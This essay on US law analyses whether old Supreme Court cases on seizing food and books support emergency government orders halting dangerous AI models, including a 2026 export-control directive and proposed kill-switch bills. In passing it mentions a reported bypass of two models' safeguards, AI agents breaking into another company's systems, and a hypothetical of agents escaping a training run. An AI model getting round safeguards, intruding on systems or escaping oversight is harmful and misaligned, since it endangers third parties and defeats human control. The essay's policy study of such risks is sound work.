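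The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to have a shutdown capability. As Lieu's office describes it, the poll did not cover letting the government use that capability without a hearing, and a person could easily support the requirement but have doubts about that power.

Anthropic's position on the shutdown power is less clear. It wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, and its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed California's report. In the remarks Jefferson Public Radio reported, he praised the report's treatment of independent evaluation but did not endorse the shutdown power.

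During the debate over the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that kill switches would make programmers hesitate to build on openly shared models, since somebody might later have to shut those models down. This is a serious objection to making developers responsible for every copy of a model they have given away. It applies less to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which people use through their developers' own services.

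President Trump opposes slowing AI development. Jefferson Public Radio reported that he sees the United States as competing with China and has described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". However, his administration issued the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. If Congress passes nothing, officials who want to stop a model quickly may well use export law again, under which court review is limited.

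## Does the reasoning carry over to a dangerous AI model?

The reasoning of the two cases carries over fairly well to an order that briefly takes a model offline and preserves its weights. It gives much weaker support for a long halt, and the weakest for deleting the weights. Halting a model may also restrict speech as well as property, an objection neither case addressed.

Little published work considers how the 1908 and 1950 decisions apply to AI. The closest is *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which asks what hearing the government would owe an AI company before revoking its license. It relies mainly on later cases about licenses and jobs. Beyond that, applying the two decisions to AI is a matter of inference, and a court could read them differently.

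### The argument in five premises

Neither opinion lists its premises, but their combined argument has five:

1. The thing is itself harmful.
2. Waiting for a hearing would leave the public exposed to it.
3. A legislature decided that officials should act first.
4. The owner gets a full hearing later.
5. Only property is at stake.

Neither case fit all five premises well, since the poultry was in a freezer and the vitamins were harmless. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for the government both times, mainly because lawmakers had chosen to allow seizure before a hearing and the owner could go to court afterwards. The third and fourth premises therefore matter most, and the two cases offer little support for an AI order that doesn't meet them, however dangerous the model is.

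### Is the model itself harmful?

An inspector can usually smell a bad barrel of poultry, but officials often have to predict from tests what somebody might do with an AI model. The model may also have many lawful uses. A model that can find weak points in a hospital's computers can help a criminal break in or help the hospital's staff fix them first. The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 followed a report of a way around their safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*.

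The government's best reply comes from the vitamin case, in which Justice Douglas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that an owner does not gain a right to a hearing "merely because the danger of injury may be more apparent or immediate" in one case than in another. If Congress can skip the prior hearing for a harmless capsule, it can presumably skip one for a model that might help somebody attack a hospital.

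But the government could seize the capsules only because of what the booklet claimed for them, and the same capsules would have been lawful with an honest booklet. The closest AI equivalent is a developer that makes false claims about its model, such as saying that it refuses to help with hacking when it often helps. *Ewing* would support stopping sales until the developer corrected the claim. If the developer has described its model accurately, the government has to show that the model is dangerous, and *Ewing* did not involve a dangerous product.

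*Lawton v. Steele* may help the government more here. A fishing net is harmless in itself, but New York could treat it as a nuisance when somebody used it to fish illegally. Lawmakers could likewise treat a model as a nuisance because of how people use it. The developer would reply that most of its customers use the model lawfully, and that officials should go after the few who don't.

Lawmakers can also make harm easier to prove by defining it. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill, defines catastrophic risk to include a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. But if officials could halt any model that posed such a risk, a later hearing would still be about a forecast of harm.

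The Massachusetts rule about imported rags suggests a simpler approach. A law could cover every model that scores above a set level on a particular hacking test. The developer could dispute the score but could not argue that its model was safe despite it. Officials would make fewer mistakes under such a law, but they might halt some useful models that posed little danger.

AI evidence is better in one respect than the evidence in the poultry case. A jury could not examine poultry that inspectors had already burned, but if the developer keeps the model's weights, its experts and the government's can repeat the same test in front of each other. A model may give different answers to the same question, so they would have to agree on how many times to run the test, but that seems manageable.

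The government also has a much stronger case after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in showed that the agents could get into another company's systems, though officials would still have had to decide whether it was likely to happen again.

### Does waiting leave the public exposed?

Most of the largest AI companies host their models, so customers use them over the internet and never receive the weights. The developer can switch off such a model and store the weights, which do not decay. A developer could therefore raise the Chicago storage company's objection that there was time for a hearing.

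The objection doesn't show that the hearing must come before the model goes offline. During a prior hearing, customers could keep using the model, and someone who knew how to get around its safeguards might do serious damage in an afternoon. But once the model is offline, customers can no longer misuse it, so the government has little reason to delay the hearing.

Justice Peckham's question about how to stop anyone removing the food during the wait is harder to answer for a model's weights. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so nobody may notice. The developer could also keep using the model internally. Anyone can check whether a public service still responds, but to check internal use, the government would need inspectors, computer records or help from the company's cloud provider. *The Frontier Act* lists storage among the sources of catastrophic risk, so it apparently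 treats even an unused model as potentially dangerous.

The risk of theft is mainly a reason to guard the weights better. A court could order the developer to encrypt them and store them offline, much as a marshal can leave seized food in a warehouse under the court's control. Deletion would protect the public more only if nobody could keep the weights secure, and only if it happened before a theft, because deleting the developer's copy would leave a stolen copy intact.

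If the developer has published the weights, the premise fails for a different reason. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication. An emergency halt order could stop the developer from running its own copy or offering new downloads, but people who already had the weights could keep using them. The public would be exposed to those copies whether or not officials held a hearing first.

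For a hosted model, a halt that preserves the weights is much easier to defend than deletion. If the official was wrong, the developer can restart the model after losing some revenue and perhaps some customers. It can also use the weights to prove its case. The weights may also be very valuable, since the AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies whose systems were very expensive to develop. Their models are therefore closer to the ship in *Lawton* than to the fishing nets.

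### Did a legislature choose to act first?

Peckham and Douglas both deferred to lawmakers who had considered a type of danger and written a rule for it. Officials who act without such a rule, like those who closed the Chicago warehouse, can't rely on that deference.

Mark and Scher think Congress will have to pass new legislation before agencies can require approval for AI models. One reason is the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance.

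The June directive relied on a statute that may not have covered it. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited the Export Control Reform Act. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, although the order barred nearly all foreigners.

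The essay argues that letting a foreigner use a model may not "release" it under the export rules, because users never see the weights or the source code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology was not a release. The department could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But according to the essay, the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can work out the source code from it.

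If the essay is right, the order went beyond the statute, at least for foreigners inside the United States. It would then be more like closing the warehouse than destroying the rotten food.

The old cases give even less support to informal pressure. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If a company delays a model because of such a threat, no legislature has approved the halt, and the company may have no formal order to challenge.

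### Who has to go to court?

In *Ewing*, every seizure came with a libel action, so the government was in court at once, before a judge who could return the goods. None of the AI powers proposed or used in 2026 clearly has this feature:

| Order | Rule enacted for AI emergencies? | Who has to start a court case? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | No, it relied on export law | Anthropic or another affected party |
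| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, if Congress passes it | The company |
| Order under the California governor's proposal | Yes, if the legislature passes it | Unclear, though the developer could ask a court to suspend the order |

Congress could copy the older design by making an emergency halt order expire after a few days unless the government sues.

The kind of hearing also matters. The vitamin distributor could have had a jury trial, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act an appeals court would probably just review the government's file. A company that won would probably get no damages, so the promise of a full later hearing would protect it less than it did in 1908.

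Mark and Scher suggest that some companies may be entitled to a prior hearing. They rely on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which concerned a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident unless the driver put up money for possible damages. The state did not consider whether the driver might have been at fault. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. Mark and Scher think a court might likewise require a hearing before the government ended an AI company's license, but they accept that there may be no time for one if the model poses an imminent danger.

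They also suggest that AI licenses should expire unless renewed. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it, because he had no claim to the job after the year ended. An AI company would similarly have a weaker claim to a license that had expired. This would help the government when a license was due for renewal, but not in an emergency during its term.

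### Why books need a prior hearing

Douglas limited his rule to cases where "only property rights are concerned". A bookseller's stock is property too, but seizing it also prevents the public from reading the books. The Supreme Court has therefore refused to let officials seize books the way they seize spoiled food.

*Marcus v. Search Warrant*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1961, began when a Missouri judge issued warrants for obscene publications on one police officer's word, without looking at any of them. Officers in Kansas City took about 11,000 copies of 280 publications, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The state courts found only 100 of the 280 obscene, but by then the police had kept the other 180, including works on psychology and marriage, off the market for more than two months.

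The state supreme court had compared the publications to gambling equipment, which the police could seize under an ordinary warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison because it is often hard to tell an obscene book from a lawful one, and the officers had decided quickly at the newsstands. It also repeated an earlier comment that the Constitution lets a state make food sellers "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but does not let it treat booksellers that way.

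Officials took more care in the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *A Quantity of Books v. Kansas* (1964). The state's attorney general named 59 novels and gave seven books to a judge, who examined them for 45 minutes. The sheriff then seized 1,715 copies of 31 titles. The seller got a hearing ten days later and a final one about seven weeks after the seizure. The judge found all 31 novels obscene.

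The seizure was still unconstitutional. Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the seller should have had a hearing before the sheriff took all the copies, and that a full hearing afterwards did not cure the mistake. Justice Douglas, who had written the vitamin opinion, also voted against Kansas, but he joined Justice Black, who thought the procedure did not matter because the state could not ban such books at all.

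A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Fort Wayne Books, Inc. v. Indiana* (1989). Indiana had used a racketeering law against three adult bookstores after a judge heard only from the state. The sheriff padlocked the stores and officials removed the contents. The Court noted that nobody ever set a trial date. The state argued that it was seizing the assets of a criminal business, whatever the books contained.

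The Court held that officials need more than probable cause to take a book out of circulation completely. They must first prove their case at a hearing where the seller can respond. Probable cause is enough to seize a single copy as evidence. Officials can't avoid the hearing requirement by calling the sale of obscene books "racketeering" or a "nuisance". The Court left open whether officials could seize a store's other property before trial.

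In *Ewing*, probable cause was enough for eleven seizures of vitamins without a prior hearing. But if halting a model is like seizing books, the government can't rely on *Ewing* to skip that hearing.

### Is AI code or output speech?

The answer may differ for the code that people write to train and run a model, the weights that training produces, and the text the model gives its users.

Written code has the best claim to First Amendment protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel in California ruled for him, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government settled before they ruled, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Other appeals courts then held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001)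 that the First Amendment covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They also held that the government may consider what a program does when it runs, which would help the government defend an order about hacking.

Whether the First Amendment protects weights is much less clear. Mark and Scher think it probably doesn't, because weights are instructions for a machine and people don't discuss them number by number. A different Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, so courts would apply the strictest kind of review to laws restricting them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also explores the question. Mark and Scher's view seems more persuasive for weights that stay on a company's servers, since nobody outside the company receives or reads them.

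In 2025, a federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. The judge was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech", as quoted by FIRE, a free-speech group that filed a brief criticizing the ruling. But the judge let the company argue that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's messages, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

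Lyons (2026) explains in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without a final answer. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, adds that the court in *Walters*, a defamation case over a chatbot's output, did not address the question.

Supporters of First Amendment protection for AI argue mainly that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that an AI company is like an editor because it chooses the training data and decides what the model should refuse to do (Barthold, 2026, *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a related worry that, without this protection, the government could dictate which political views chatbots express.

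The argument about users is probably the stronger objection to an emergency halt order, since the order cuts off their access to the model. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, although they doubt that the model has rights of its own. Such objections reached court after the June directive, when Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion argues in its complaint that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", a category that another federal statute protects from some foreign trade controls. EFF, a digital-rights group, also opposes export controls on AI models, partly because it thinks free expression requires access to them.

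### Would the book cases apply to a halt?

If outputs are protected speech, the developer has a good argument that the book cases apply. An emergency halt order removes a whole model because of what some users might do with it, so other users lose help with essays, translations and legal research that nobody considers dangerous. The order is arguably broader than the seizure in Missouri, where the police at least tried to select the obscene publications. The government can't answer this objection by preserving the weights, because the Kansas sheriff also kept the novels intact while the seller waited for a hearing.

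The government would reply that it wants to stop a model from breaking into computers and has no interest in suppressing the views in its output. It could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookstore where prostitution took place. It could also point out that nobody was in physical danger while a Kansas court considered some novels, whereas a week's delay in halting a model might allow an attack.

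This reply seems right for a model that carries out attacks itself. It is weaker if the model only explains how an attack works, since a textbook might do the same. It fails if officials use safety as an excuse to punish a developer for criticizing them. A judge found that this had likely happened in the dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

Mark and Scher think a requirement to get approval before releasing an AI model would probably survive a court challenge, even if the First Amendment covers such models. They treat it as an "administrative prior restraint", meaning a licensing rule that stops speech before anyone hears it but includes procedural safeguards. They expect courts to be much stricter about secrecy rules for AI research, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

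Adequate safeguards might resemble those in a New York law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957). An official had to name a book and show it to a judge, who could temporarily stop its sale. The seller could get a trial within a day of answering the charge, and the judge had to decide within two days of the trial. An AI law could similarly require officials to name the model and show their test results to a judge before an order to halt it took effect, and require a decision within days.

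### Three invented halts

Suppose Congress lets an official issue an emergency halt order against an AI company without a hearing, and gives the company a court hearing afterwards. Tests suggest that the company's hosted model could help an amateur break into hospital computers. Nobody outside the company has the weights. The official is considering whether to order the company to take the model offline for seven days but keep the weights, to stop training any new model for six months, or to delete the weights.

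| Premise | Seven days offline, weights kept | Six months without training | Deletion of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing is harmful | Plausible, and both sides can repeat the tests | Weaker, because the order concerns models that do not exist yet | Plausible, but nobody can repeat the tests afterwards |
| Waiting exposes the public | Strong if customers could misuse the model before a hearing | Weak, unless the training itself is dangerous | Weak if the company can store the weights securely |
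| A legislature chose to act first | Yes, if the law covers taking a model offline | Only if the law also covers training | Only if the law also allows destruction |
| A full hearing comes later | Useful if it comes within the week | Useful only if it comes early in the six months | Too late to restore the weights |
| Only property is at stake | Disputed, because users lose access for a week | Disputed, because the company loses its choices about training | Disputed, because users lose the model permanently |

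The seven-day order fits a dangerous AI model best. The company would lose a week's revenue, and the official could let it restart the model immediately if the order proved to be a mistake. Customers could suffer, including hospitals that use the model to defend their computers, whereas nobody relied on the 47 barrels in that way. The official could reduce this harm by ordering the company to block only the dangerous requests, if it can do that reliably. The law would also have to stop the official from renewing the order every week without going to court, or the order could last as long as the six-month one.

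An order against training is harder to compare with either old case, because the government would be preventing the company from making something. The company might have less property to protect, since Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize a private interest in a model before it exists, although the money already spent on it could change that. But the company would still be paying for staff and computers it could not fully use, and under Barthold's theory its choices about training are protected. If agents were escaping from a training run, the official might have good reason to stop it at once. That would justify a halt of a few days to that run, and the government could argue for the rest of the six months at a hearing.

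The case for deleting a model without a prior hearing has to rest almost entirely on the 1908 decision, since the officials in the vitamin case could not destroy anything before a court had ruled. The 1908 decision relied on the owner's right to sue for damages afterwards. A developer today probably could not win such a suit, and the deleted model might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An official would have the strongest case for deletion if someone were in the middle of stealing the weights. Even then, the company could usually stop the theft by disconnecting the servers. If it could not, the official could have an encrypted copy made for the court before deleting the rest, so that the company could recover the model if it won.
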